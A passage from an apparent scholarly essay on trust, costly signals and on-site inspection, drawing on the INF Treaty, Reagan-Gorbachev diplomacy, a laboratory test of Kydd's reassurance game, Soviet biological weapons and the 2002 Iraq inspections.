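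The Soviet military seems to have minded losing weapons more than admitting inspectors. Savranskaya and Blanton call the inclusion of the SS-23, or Oka, the most controversial development in the negotiations. The army had tested this new missile only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit, but still had to destroy all 239 of them. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze kept Marshal Akhromeyev out of the meeting with the American secretary of state, George Shultz, until they had made the concession. The next day's press coverage made it look as if Akhromeyev had been there throughout. Sokolov, the defence minister, called the decision a "state crime". As at Stockholm, the public account left out a quarrel that might have helped to convince Washington that Gorbachev was sincere.

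In papers from October 1987, Soviet officials wrote that the Oka could really fly up to 600 kilometres and suggested not telling the Americans. Hiding the figure would not have saved the missile, which Gorbachev had already agreed to destroy. But some officials were still inclined to conceal military facts even as their government was accepting the most intrusive inspections it had ever allowed.

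### Did trust come first?

At the signing, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", which treats trust and verification as separate but complementary. Another common view is that verification replaces trust, because a side that can check everything that matters doesn't need to believe the other's promises. The Obama administration defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran this way, saying it rested on verification, not trust.

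Wheeler and colleagues reject both views. They argue that trust comes first, and that Gorbachev's trust in Reagan was necessary but not sufficient for the treaty.

They place the turning point at Reykjavik. According to Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, Gorbachev came home saying that he could work with Reagan. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before. The concessions of February, June and July 1987 followed. Each was politically risky for Gorbachev because the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' loss of the Senate had weakened Reagan. Even if Reagan was sincere, he might have been unable to deliver what he promised, leaving Gorbachev exposed to hardliners at home.

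The timing supports only part of this argument. Gorbachev had already accepted on-site inspection at Stockholm that summer, and he accepted it in principle for INF missiles during the Reykjavik meeting. Trust that grew out of Reykjavik could explain why he later agreed to the details of inspection, but not why he accepted the principle.

Some of the evidence also comes from memoirs written after the Cold War had ended well. In his memoirs Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a milestone, but at the time he told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new, and he complained to Shultz himself of American "extortion". Wheeler and colleagues report this difference, but it should make readers more cautious about the other recollections. Their argument also risks being circular. They treat willingness to accept vulnerability as the main sign of trust, so the concessions can't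 also serve as independent proof that trust caused them.

A rival explanation is that Gorbachev did not feel very vulnerable. Several scholars, including Kydd, have argued that the Soviet nuclear arsenal gave him a margin of safety. Wheeler and colleagues reply that vulnerability depends on perception, and that many Soviet officers thought the concessions dangerous. The officers did think so, but Gorbachev made the decision. In January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognized there was no real risk, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. If Gorbachev believed that, he needed little personal trust in Reagan to make the concessions.

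The United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than thirty years, so earlier Soviet leaders could have had reciprocal inspection. Their refusal is hard to explain if verification replaces trust. Gorbachev may have accepted inspection because he trusted Reagan, but his view of secrecy or the pressure of a weak economy could also explain the change.

The American retreat also fits poorly with the view that inspection simply makes up for missing trust. If it did, the suspicious Reagan administration should have wanted as much inspection as possible, but it settled for less because it would have to undergo the same inspections. Inspecting a rival reduces the need to trust it, but a state that is inspected must accept that the rival will learn things it could misuse. A state will accept this more readily if it trusts the rival or has little to lose from what the inspectors learn.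 Under the INF Treaty each side was both inspector and host, so verification could both replace some trust and require some.

Wheeler and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even if the two leaders trusted each other, they needed strict verification to win over officials in both governments who did not trust the other side. They also think that accepting inspection can increase trust afterwards. Richter similarly judges that the baseline inspections, which largely confirmed the declared figures, improved each side's view of the other's intentions.

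Wheeler and colleagues explain Gorbachev's concessions by his trust in Reagan, while in Kydd's model such concessions are costly signals that could raise Reagan's trust in Gorbachev. Both accounts could be true of the same treaty, even though Kydd's seems to reverse cause and effect, because they mostly concern different people's trust.

Kydd disagrees with Wheeler and colleagues about how much trust a state needs before it can take a first step. In Kydd's model, a security-seeking state can take one at any level of trust above zero, but low trust restricts it to small steps. Intrusive inspection of nuclear forces is not a small step, so Wheeler and colleagues may be right that it needed more trust than the superpowers had in 1983.

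Prior trust also makes the signal harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that Reykjavik raised Gorbachev's trust in Reagan from 0.1 to 1/3. With the payoffs used earlier, the largest first step that a security-seeking leader would take rises from 0.25 to 2. But the smallest step that would deter every expansionist leader also rises, from 0.20 to 0.67, because an expansionist who thinks his rival is well-meaning has more to gain by deceiving him. Neither type would accept an inspection agreement with stakes of 0.5 at the lower level of trust, but at the higher level every security-seeking leader and some expansionists would. If Gorbachev's trust in Reagan made Soviet acceptance possible, Washington needed a larger concession from him before it could be confident of his intentions.

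## How the other side reads the signal

Bayes' rule describes how much a concession should raise a rival's trust. But the officials who receive it may not reason that way, and those who do may still disagree about what an expansionist would have done in the sender's place. Washington in the late 1980s is a good test case because, as Walsh points out, scholars know much more about how officials made decisions there than in Moscow.

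### What changed minds in Washington

Kydd compared his theory with American reactions to Gorbachev. According to Walsh, he used a wide sample of political leaders, commentators and newspaper editorials, not just a few key officials. The Soviet offers of 1985, such as proposals to stop testing nuclear weapons and to stop deploying intermediate-range missiles, gave up little and did little to change American beliefs about Soviet motives. Trust rose later, when Gorbachev did things that would have set back an expansionist's aims. He accepted the "zero option", the American proposal to abolish intermediate-range missiles. He also took his army out of Afghanistan, cut his conventional forces unilaterally and let anti-Communist revolutions succeed in Eastern Europe. Kydd found that opinion changed across the political spectrum, from the liberal left to conservatives such as Reagan and his secretary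 of state, George Shultz.

Walsh names these four acts as particularly important in Kydd's account. Inspection is not one of them and appears only as part of the INF Treaty. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo lists similar costly Soviet acts in her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013): the lopsided missile cuts, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the political reforms of 1988. She considers Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 not costly enough to count. Accepting inspection at Stockholm was more than a proposal, but it came in that early period, when few Americans were changing their minds.

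There are at least two plausible reasons why inspection counted for so little. Gorbachev accepted the inspectors and the destruction of his missiles in the same treaty, so nobody in Washington had to decide what accepting inspectors would have meant by itself. American leaders also talked about inspection mainly as a safeguard. When he signed the treaty, Reagan praised "the most stringent verification regime in history", as Wheeler and colleagues report. Someone who values inspectors because they will catch a cheat has no particular reason to treat the other side's acceptance of them as evidence of whether it wanted to cheat.

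Kydd's evidence shows that trust rose after the costly acts, as his model predicts. But Reagan and Gorbachev were also meeting regularly in those years, and the Soviet political system was changing. Any of these three things could have raised trust. The reasons particular officials gave for their increased trust can help tell these causes apart.

### Leaders and intelligence agencies

Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials to learn which evidence people use to judge an adversary's intentions. One of her three cases is Reagan's second term.

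Reagan changed his mind slowly. In December 1985, just after first meeting Gorbachev, he still thought the new leader was committed to traditional Soviet goals. In 1986 he saw some improvement in attitude but said he had no illusions about what the Soviets ultimately wanted. He recalled in his memoirs that in the spring of 1987 there was still "a lot of uncertainty regarding the Soviets". The Stockholm rules had come into force that January, and they may have eased his doubts but had not removed them.

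Soviet acceptance of the American terms on missiles influenced Reagan and Shultz during 1987, and two developments in 1988 persuaded them. When Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, both men concluded that the Soviet Union had abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, its claim to a right to intervene in any allied state where communist rule was in danger. Shultz said his colleagues had understood the doctrine to mean "never letting go". Then Gorbachev proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, limits on terms of office and independent courts. In Moscow that year, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

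So far this fits the theory of costly signals fairly well, but Reagan also relied on evidence that had required almost no sacrifice from Gorbachev. He repeatedly attributed his new view to the impression Gorbachev had made on him at their four summits, and he came to call him a friend. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits, he took it as an important sign. Jack Matlock, his ambassador in Moscow, recalled that once Reagan and Shultz began meeting Gorbachev, they went by their personal impressions and instincts. Yarhi-Milo calls such evidence *vivid*, meaning concrete, personal and emotionally engaging. Leaders remember it better than tables of weapons and give it more weight.

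An expansionist leader can also make a good impression in person, so vivid evidence from personal meetings does not separate expansionist leaders from peaceful ones. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times during the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March. Chamberlain judged Hitler in much the same way that Reagan judged Gorbachev, and it is hard to see how Chamberlain could have detected the danger by that method.

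The American intelligence agencies used different evidence. In their joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, they inferred Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet military strength, which they were overestimating. From 1985 to 1987 they wrote that Gorbachev wanted a period of calm to slow American weapons programmes and preserve Soviet military power, and they treated his arms control initiatives as propaganda. After the INF Treaty, they judged that the Soviet Union could still wage a nuclear war as well as before, which was probably true but was weak evidence of whether it wanted one. According to Yarhi-Milo, they did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they issued an estimate that still described the Warsaw Pact's intentions as hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

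Reagan and Shultz largely ignored these estimates. Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates, whose 1987 memorandum on Gorbachev's "breathing space" reflected the agencies' thinking. Shultz later said he had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union.

This division matters for inspection because the decision to accept inspectors is different evidence from what they find. The agencies rarely drew conclusions about Soviet aims from behaviour, such as accepting inspectors, but they did use evidence about military strength, such as the inspectors' counts of missiles and troops. Similarly, when Gorbachev announced large cuts in his forces in Eastern Europe in December 1988, American assessments of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the cuts had begun. If intelligence agencies treat inspection in the same way, a state that opens its bases should expect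 them to give it little credit for the decision and to respond to the results, perhaps years later.

A president might respond sooner, especially to something he had asked for himself. From 1987 Reagan asked Gorbachev, among other things, to be more open about Soviet security policy, and he regarded Gorbachev's responses to such requests as significant whether or not they were costly. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspection could have impressed him for this reason, though the exit permits are a clearer example.

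### The man who was not persuaded

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, saw the same Soviet concessions and did not change his mind. In 1990 he wrote that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty that Reagan had sought for seven years. But he did not think that the treaty or the retreat from Afghanistan meant Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". In 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist.

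One explanation Yarhi-Milo suggests is that Weinberger may have dismissed evidence that contradicted what he already believed. Another is that he met Soviet leaders less often than Reagan and Shultz did, so he had less vivid evidence.

Weinberger's view may have been consistent with Bayes' rule. If he thought that an expansionist Soviet leader with a failing economy would also have signed the treaty and left Afghanistan, then neither act gave him a reason to change his mind. But he could dismiss almost any concession with the same reasoning. If he could not have named one that an expansionist would refuse, then no Soviet act could have persuaded him, and his opinion no longer depended on what the Soviets did.

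This qualifies Walsh's expectation that a series of costly signals will make the views of hawks and doves converge. The expectation holds if the two groups start with different levels of trust but agree on which acts an expansionist would avoid. Shultz and Weinberger seem to have also disagreed about which acts those were, and more signals of the same kind could not have settled that disagreement.

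### Did Washington become confident?

In a chapter called *The End of the Cold War*, the offensive realist Sebastian Rosato examines the early Soviet arms control initiatives, Moscow's search for a grand compromise, the INF Treaty and its aftermath, and the later Soviet retrenchment. In each case he finds that both governments remained "acutely uncertain" about each other's intentions. He concludes that even in the last two years of the Cold War, neither side came close to trusting the other. The United States kept competing, and the Soviet Union stopped only because it could not afford to continue.

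Part of Rosato's disagreement with Kydd disappears once the direction of a change in trust is separated from its size. In the earlier example, a concession three times as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one raised a government's trust from 0.2 to 0.43. The government learned a good deal but still thinks its rival is more likely hostile than not. Kydd could call it increasingly trusting, and Rosato could call it acutely uncertain.

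They do conflict over where American opinion ended up. In Walsh's summary, Kydd holds that the costly signals led most American decision-makers and analysts to conclude that Moscow preferred cooperation to exploitation. Reagan seems to have reached that conclusion. When a reporter asked him in Moscow in 1988 whether he could declare the Cold War over, he answered, "I think right now, of course." Weinberger and the intelligence agencies had not reached it, nor had the George H. W. Bush administration when it took office in January 1989. In February, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Bush Team Talks Cold War Tactics as Gorbachev Tries a New Contest* criticised the new officials for seeing Soviet policies as tactical manoeuvres and believing that Gorbachev would have to keep making concessions if Washington stood firm. Their first defence budget contained no important changes from Reagan's.

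By then the INF Treaty had been in force for eight months, and American inspectors had already visited the listed Soviet missile sites. Bush's team had the treaty and the inspectors' findings but lacked Reagan's feeling that he knew Gorbachev. The return to caution suggests that much of the trust of 1988 was personal. Rosato therefore seems right about much of the American government up to 1989, although his conclusion fits Reagan poorly.

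Continued military competition is weaker evidence for his view than it may appear. A government can think a rival's leader is probably sincere and still keep its weapons, because weapons take years to replace and the leader could lose power next month. Domestic politics can also keep officials from acting on their beliefs, and Walsh's two cases from 1989 and 1990 show how large the gap between belief and action can be.

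The first case is German unification. The Bush administration wanted a united Germany in NATO, and Democrats in Congress broadly agreed. To make this easier for Moscow to accept, Bush persuaded the allies at a London summit in July 1990 to call nuclear weapons "truly weapons of last resort" and to invite Eastern European governments to send representatives to NATO. The alliance also dropped its doctrine of "forward defense" against a Soviet attack, and Germany was to commit to a limit on the size of its army.

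The second case is economic aid, which was limited more by money than by goodwill. Officials at the State Department and the National Security Council wanted to reward Poland and Hungary for their political reforms. The treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, thought aid without economic reform would be wasted, and Bush worried about the budget deficit. The administration's package for Poland included a $100 million fund for private enterprise and $15 million to clean up pollution in Kraków. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later called their programme for Poland "embarrassingly meager". Hungary got a $25 million fund and $5 million for an environmental centre. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved $1.2 billion for the two countries over three years.

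The same government was reading the same Soviet signals in both cases. A Soviet official would have put American trust far too low if he judged it by the aid, and might have put it too high if he judged it by the London summit. So a state that accepts inspection and gets little in return can't safely conclude that its rival has learned nothing.

### Defying the generals in public

Bowen takes up the related question of why governments don't believe costly signals as consistently as we would expect if cost is what makes a signal believable. He chose three Soviet signals from each of three groups: strategic arms control, cuts in conventional forces, and steps to reduce tension. American officials misjudged the Soviet troop cuts of 1956 but assessed those of 1960 and 1988 correctly, so the kind of signal alone does not explain the difference.

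Bowen's explanation is that officials look at who will suffer if the signal fails. A secure leader can shift the consequences onto the population or the state as a whole, but a leader who has defied the army or the party elite, and has given up some control over politics at home, can't avoid them as easily. He finds that this explains the nine cases better than the disposition of the officials receiving the signal or their personal meetings with the other side.

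The political reforms of 1988 fit his argument well. Gorbachev publicly proposed competitive elections and independent courts, which would have reduced his own control. Yarhi-Milo quotes a compatible study by Mark Haas. Haas found that most American leaders believed Gorbachev was committed to liberal change only after he proposed major democratic institutions, and that greater tolerance and respect for human rights had not convinced them.

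Accepting inspection does not fit the idea of a costly signal well. Gorbachev defied his generals over inspection before the Stockholm agreement, but the West did not see that quarrel, so it could not make his peaceful intent more credible.

Gorbachev could have let his quarrel with the generals become public, but that would have had drawbacks. Generals who have lost an argument in private may find it harder to go along once everyone knows they lost. Governments can also stage disagreements, so the Americans might have doubted that the quarrel was real. Even a quarrel they believed would have been a mixed signal. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish trust in a leader's good faith from trust in the leader's ability to deliver. A marshal shouting about treason is evidence of Gorbachev's good faith, but it also suggests that somebody might remove him. An American official who saw this could reasonably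 have trusted Gorbachev more while having less confidence in the Soviet Union.

### Washington's restraint

In Kydd's game, two security-seeking states both cooperate. But the United States did not match Gorbachev's concessions of 1986 and 1987, as Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge. Gorbachev kept making them, and told his critics in Moscow that retreating would only strengthen the conservatives around Reagan.

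Wheeler and colleagues explain Gorbachev's persistence with a distinction from the scholar Ken Booth. *Positive reciprocation* answers a concession with one of similar value. *Negative reciprocation* means only that the other side does not use the concession to make the conceding state less secure. They argue that the Reagan administration offered negative reciprocation, and that this was enough to keep him going.

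Their main witness is Abraham Sofaer, who was Shultz's legal adviser. Looking back twenty years after Reykjavik, Sofaer described three principles that the administration had followed:

- *Regime acceptance*: it would not try to overthrow the Soviet system or undermine its legitimacy.
- *Limited linkage*: it would keep negotiating on arms despite disputes over matters such as human rights and espionage.
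- *Rhetorical restraint*: it would not crow in public when Moscow did something Washington wanted.

Sofaer thought that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze came to trust Reagan and Shultz because they could rely on this conduct.

Rhetorical restraint probably mattered more than it seems. If Bowen is right that leaders become believable by taking on powerful groups at home, then the most believable leaders are also the easiest to damage. An American official who boasted of having forced inspectors on Moscow would have given the Soviet generals their best argument. Regime acceptance affects inspection more directly, because a host without Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown has less to lose by letting inspectors in.

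Sofaer's account warrants caution because he was describing his own administration's conduct, long after the policy had turned out well. Gorbachev also could not have learned much about American intentions from silence alone, since a government that hoped to exploit the Soviet Union later would also have had reason to keep quiet while the concessions were still coming in. Silence may have been enough because he only needed to judge whether the next concession would be safe to make, and not having suffered from the last one was useful evidence of that.

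### A laboratory test

Historical cases allow too many explanations. Reagan had summits, intelligence reports and his own temperament to go on, and researchers can't repeat 1987 with smaller stakes. Yoder and Haynes therefore ran Kydd's game as a laboratory experiment at Purdue University, where they could vary trust and stakes while keeping the rest of the game constant.

The experimenters recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. For each game they paired players at random, assigned each player security-seeking or expansionist payoffs, and told both the probability that the other was security-seeking (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). The stakes of the first round were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type, and said how sure they were, earning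 50 cents if the guess was right. Then they played the second round for real money, with a dollar as the best outcome.

The experimenters deliberately gave the theory an easy test. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that every security-seeking player will cooperate in the first round, and in 14 of them that any two such players will go on to cooperate in the second. If people failed to reassure each other even under these conditions, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

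Kydd's mechanism did work. As the stakes rose, both types cooperated less often in the first round, but cooperation fell faster among expansionists. Security-seeking players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. A partner's cooperation also raised players' confidence in that partner more when cooperating had been riskier.

A rough calculation converts these shares into changes in trust. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, about half of all players were security-seeking. A share of 60% then means that a security-seeking player was one and a half times as likely as an expansionist to cooperate, and a share of 85% means nearly six times. If an observer's trust starts at 0.2, a concession with the 60% share would raise it to 0.27, and one with the 85% share would raise it to about 0.59. Even after the stronger signal,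 the observer would still see roughly a 40% chance that the rival is hostile.

As the model also predicts, cooperation between security-seeking players was most common at middling stakes, but it was far less common than predicted. Across all levels of trust, it peaked at stakes of 0.6, where just over 40% of these pairs cooperated in the second round. When trust started at 2/3, it peaked at 54%, at stakes of 1. When trust started at 1/3, pairs who both wanted to cooperate failed to do so 60 to 80% of the time, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. These results led Yoder and Haynes to reject Kydd's claim that starting trust doesn't matter.

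Some of the failure came from players who were too careful and earned less as a result. When a security-seeking player would have done better to cooperate first, given how others actually played, players defected 43.4% of the time. With trust at 2/3 and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating first earned an average of 91 cents, while defecting first earned only 65.

Dislike of risk may explain part of this, but the careful players also read their partners differently. Yoder and Haynes compared security-seeking players who cooperated first with those who defected, in conditions where cooperating first was the sensible choice. After seeing a partner cooperate, the cooperators raised their trust by an average of 0.254 and the defectors by 0.189. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time against 79% for the cooperators. Playing more games did not noticeably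 change how people played.

Another result is more encouraging for anyone trying to read a signal. The model predicts that when trust is high and stakes are low, every expansionist will cooperate at first, so a friendly first move should reveal nothing about a player's type. In the experiment, many expansionist players did not cooperate at first, which made a friendly first move some evidence of peaceful intent. It would be unwise to count on this between governments, which have more time to plan a deception than students playing for a few dollars.

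### What students can show about statesmen

Yoder and Haynes argue that the students in their sample might stray further from the model than foreign ministers would, because they presumably have less experience of strategic bargaining. If costlier signals are more informative even among students, the same is probably true among professionals. Professionals might also come closer to the high rates of cooperation that the model predicts, so the shortfall seen in the laboratory may be smaller among them.

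Yoder and Haynes cite some evidence that the populations differ. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz found that undergraduates and military officers made different choices, gathered different amounts of information and responded differently to uncertainty. But that earlier research used realistic stories about foreign policy, where an officer's training would matter more than in an abstract game. Yoder and Haynes also think their students, many from a highly ranked economics programme, were well able to understand the incentives.

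It may be wrong to assume that officials are more rational than students. Weinberger had decades of experience and ample access to intelligence, yet by his own account he revised his view of Soviet intentions less than the average defector in the laboratory revised an opinion of a stranger. Experience may teach people to read signals, but it may also give them more reasons to dismiss the ones they dislike.

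The experiment also leaves out most of what seems to have influenced people in Washington. The players could not meet, had no generals to defy or voters to persuade, and knew exactly how much was at stake. A government offered inspection has to estimate how much the host is exposing and how much cheating the inspectors would prevent, and it can easily get both wrong. The laboratory results are therefore closer to a best case for reading an offer of inspection than to a typical one.

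The players' starting beliefs were artificial too. They saw on a screen how likely their partner was to be friendly, whereas officials bring convictions built up over a career. *The Price of Peace*, by Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, uses a survey experiment to examine *motivated reasoning*, the habit of accepting evidence that suits one's existing views and looking for faults in evidence that doesn't. Yoder and Haynes cite it as one of very few experimental studies of reassurance.

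In Yarhi-Milo's account, hawks tend to explain a friendly act as a trick or the product of economic need, and pay closer attention to costly acts that look hostile. If she is right, inspection will do most to reassure officials who were already fairly relaxed about the rival. The most suspicious officials, whose consent a government may need before it can respond, will be the last to change their minds.

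Yoder and Haynes similarly conclude from their results that worst-case thinking is a trait only some people have. If the international system forced states to assume the worst, as offensive realists argue, all the players in their study should have done so, but many did not. Yoder and Haynes also cite earlier experiments by Kertzer and McGraw that support this conclusion. Offensive realism may therefore be wrong about what a rational government must do but still describe some of the people who run governments.

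## When an expansionist state would also accept

Weinberger overstated his case, but he was right that an expansionist leader can have good reasons to admit inspectors. One is to mimic a peaceful state, which is worthwhile in the reassurance game when the first step is small. An expansionist may also accept because refusing would do it too much harm, because it is cheating where the inspectors won't look, or because a rival has threatened it with war. Even a sincere acceptance can mislead if the government that made it doesn't last.

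### Too poor to refuse

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argued in detail in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet Union could no longer bear the cost of its rivalry with the West. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. A slightly smaller gap with Germany had alarmed Britain before the First World War. Defence took 15 to 20% of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. The Soviet Union was also falling behind in electronics, on which the next generation of weapons would depend. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million.

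A week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union was not capable of another round of the arms race and that "we will lose it". Brooks and Wohlforth give more weight to the views of his hard-line opponents, because they faced the same decline without sharing his ideas. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, later said that the country had lacked the power to oppose NATO and had to keep cutting its weapons. Marshal Akhromeyev told Shultz in December 1987 that his country was in trouble and had made "such a lopsided deal on INF" for that reason.

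The treaty also removed a military threat to the Soviet Union, the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes. Gorbachev recalled that signing had removed "a pistol held to our head" (quoted in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*). An expansionist Soviet leader would also have wanted those missiles removed.

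The earlier inspection example can include this pressure. Take the version in which the agreement was worth 4 after exposure costs and inspection would have cost the expansionist 6, so that only the security-seeking state accepted. Now suppose that refusing costs either type an extra amount, *c*, such as the burden of continuing an arms race. The expansionist then accepts when

***B* − *s* + *c* > *p* × *g*.**

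With these numbers, the expansionist signs if 4 + *c* exceeds 6, which happens when it loses more than 2 by refusing. Need can therefore make signing weak evidence of peaceful intent even when a state isn't close to collapse.

Critics reply that decline doesn't determine how a government responds. Wheeler and colleagues accept that Gorbachev could hardly have won support at home if the country had been stronger. But they think Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would most likely have been more confrontational. Brown argued in *When Gorbachev Took Charge* (2010) that the views of every other Politburo member at the time are known, and that none would have undertaken radical reform. He repeated the argument in *Mikhail Gorbachev* (2021), but there he was writing mainly about democracy and Eastern Europe, so it is only indirect evidence about whether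 another leader would have accepted inspectors. According to an article in Baltic Worlds, the Soviet economy was stagnating in 1985 but not in crisis.

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, faulted Brooks and Wohlforth for neglecting the influence of the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002) that they had called retrenchment the most likely response, not the only possible one. They also asked what the hard-liners would have done instead. English had pointed to the ideas of General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff. But Gareev had wanted to shrink the armed forces, reduce the Soviet presence in Eastern Europe and drop commitments in the third world, which was a kind of retrenchment. He had also wanted a crash programme in military technology,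 although by Gorbachev's figures the military already took 80% of Soviet spending on science.

Both sides could be right, because a hard-liner who agreed that the country must spend less did not necessarily agree to let American inspectors in. Cutting an army saves money but admitting inspectors doesn't, so a poor expansionist state could cut back in secret. Brooks and Wohlforth say they are not trying to explain each Soviet bargaining position. But Washington would not have signed a missile treaty without inspections, so a leader who needed the treaty had to accept them. Brooks and Wohlforth cite documents in which two conservatives, Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov, argued for greater concessions on intermediate-range missiles.

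The timing fits the economic explanation only partly. Brooks and Wohlforth find that Gorbachev's foreign policy became radical only around 1988, once his first attempt to revive the economy had failed. The budget deficit grew from 2.4% of output in 1986 to 11% in 1989. Yet he accepted inspection at Stockholm in 1986, when his five-year plan still provided for higher military spending. Economic need therefore explains the troop cuts of December 1988 better than it explains the first inspections. (An American who knew about the planned spending would hardly have found it reassuring, of course.)

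Weakness also didn't lead to concessions everywhere. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) compares Gorbachev's acceptance of a united Germany in NATO with his refusal to return the Kurile Islands to Japan. Japan offered even more aid than Germany, and most people would have thought Germany mattered more to Soviet security. Forsberg explains the difference mainly by trust. Another possible explanation is that Gorbachev was politically weaker at home by the time he had to decide about the islands.

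Suri (2002) concludes in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* that a persuasive account must give prominence to both leaders and economic and social change. If so, an expansionist Soviet leader might well have accepted inspectors, but would have been less likely to than Gorbachev. How much less likely matters a good deal, because in the earlier Bayes example, doubling the share of expansionists who accept cut trust after acceptance from 0.43 to 0.27. A receiver who can't estimate that share should look for concessions that poverty doesn't explain. Stockholm is a fairly good example, because it removed no weapons and so saved Moscow almost nothing directly.

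### Cheating somewhere else

While American inspectors were measuring railcars at Votkinsk, Soviet scientists elsewhere were developing biological weapons. The Soviet Union was a party to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Soon after signing it, Moscow greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

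In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In April 1988, four months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, Soviet doctors were still repeating that explanation to American audiences. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

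An observer could have inferred very little about these laboratories from the open missile bases, because inspectors at a missile plant could not stop any of the work on germs. In the inspection example, *p* was zero for biological weapons. A government that cared mainly about those weapons could have admitted missile inspectors without hindering its plans, and the goodwill might even have discouraged questions about its other programs. The same worry applies to AI, since a government could admit inspectors to some projects while hiding others.

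A government can also shift a capability to another weapon without cheating. The INF Treaty required each side to destroy its missiles but let it remove the nuclear warheads first. Gassert and colleagues cite a 1990 report that warheads from the American Pershing II were about to return to Europe inside a new type of bomb.

It is harder to say what the biological programme showed about Gorbachev. It began long before he took power, and how much he knew about it in his first years is disputed. He certainly knew by May 1990, when the American and British ambassadors protested and Lev Zaikov, the party official in charge of the defence industry, sent him a memorandum about it. Soviet denials continued after that. This counts against the idea that Chernobyl taught him that secrecy was dangerous in itself, because that lesson would have given him good reason to open the laboratories too.

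The programme is weaker evidence that the Soviet Union was expansionist, because a security-seeking state might also have cheated if it feared that the United States had a secret programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated, recalled believing that it did, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

The best reply to the worry about cheating elsewhere is that missile inspection still verified the elimination of the SS-20s, whatever the Soviet Union was doing with biological weapons. To judge intent more widely, a receiver has to ask for access in the other field and see what happens. The Americans and British did this, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They had learned little from the Soviet Union's agreement to the visits, but their hosts' evasiveness left them more convinced that it had an offensive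 programme.

### Admitting inspectors under threat of war

Saddam Hussein readmitted UN inspectors in 2002 after nearly four years without them. On 12 September President George W. Bush demanded at the United Nations that Iraq disarm, and four days later Iraq announced that the inspectors could return without conditions. American troops were already gathering in the Gulf when the Security Council passed Resolution 1441 in November. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" and gave the inspectors unrestricted access, including to the presidential palaces disputed in the 1990s.

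Few officials in Washington took Iraq's acceptance as a sign of good faith. Vice-President Dick Cheney had warned in August that the return of inspectors would give no assurance that Iraq was complying and might create false comfort. His reasoning was sound with respect to Iraq's intentions, because both security-seeking and expansionist states will let inspectors in if the alternative is an invasion. If, for example, 99% of security-seeking states and 95% of expansionist ones would accept under such a threat, acceptance raises trust from 0.2 to just under 0.21.

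Milder pressure, however, can make acceptance more informative. In the inspection example, a security-seeking state with an exposure cost of 11 would refuse, because the agreement is worth only 10 to it. It accepts if the penalty for refusing exceeds 1, while an expansionist state in the same position accepts only if the penalty exceeds 7. Between 1 and 7, only the security-seeking state accepts, whereas both would refuse without any pressure. A threat of sanctions might fall in that range for some states, but a credible threat of war is probably far above it for nearly all of them.

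The United States was wrong to treat the inspectors' findings almost as sceptically as Iraq's decision to admit them. From late November 2002 to mid-March 2003, the inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that slightly exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began destroying the missiles when told to. The inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said in March that he needed months more. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. A later American-led survey also found no stockpiles.

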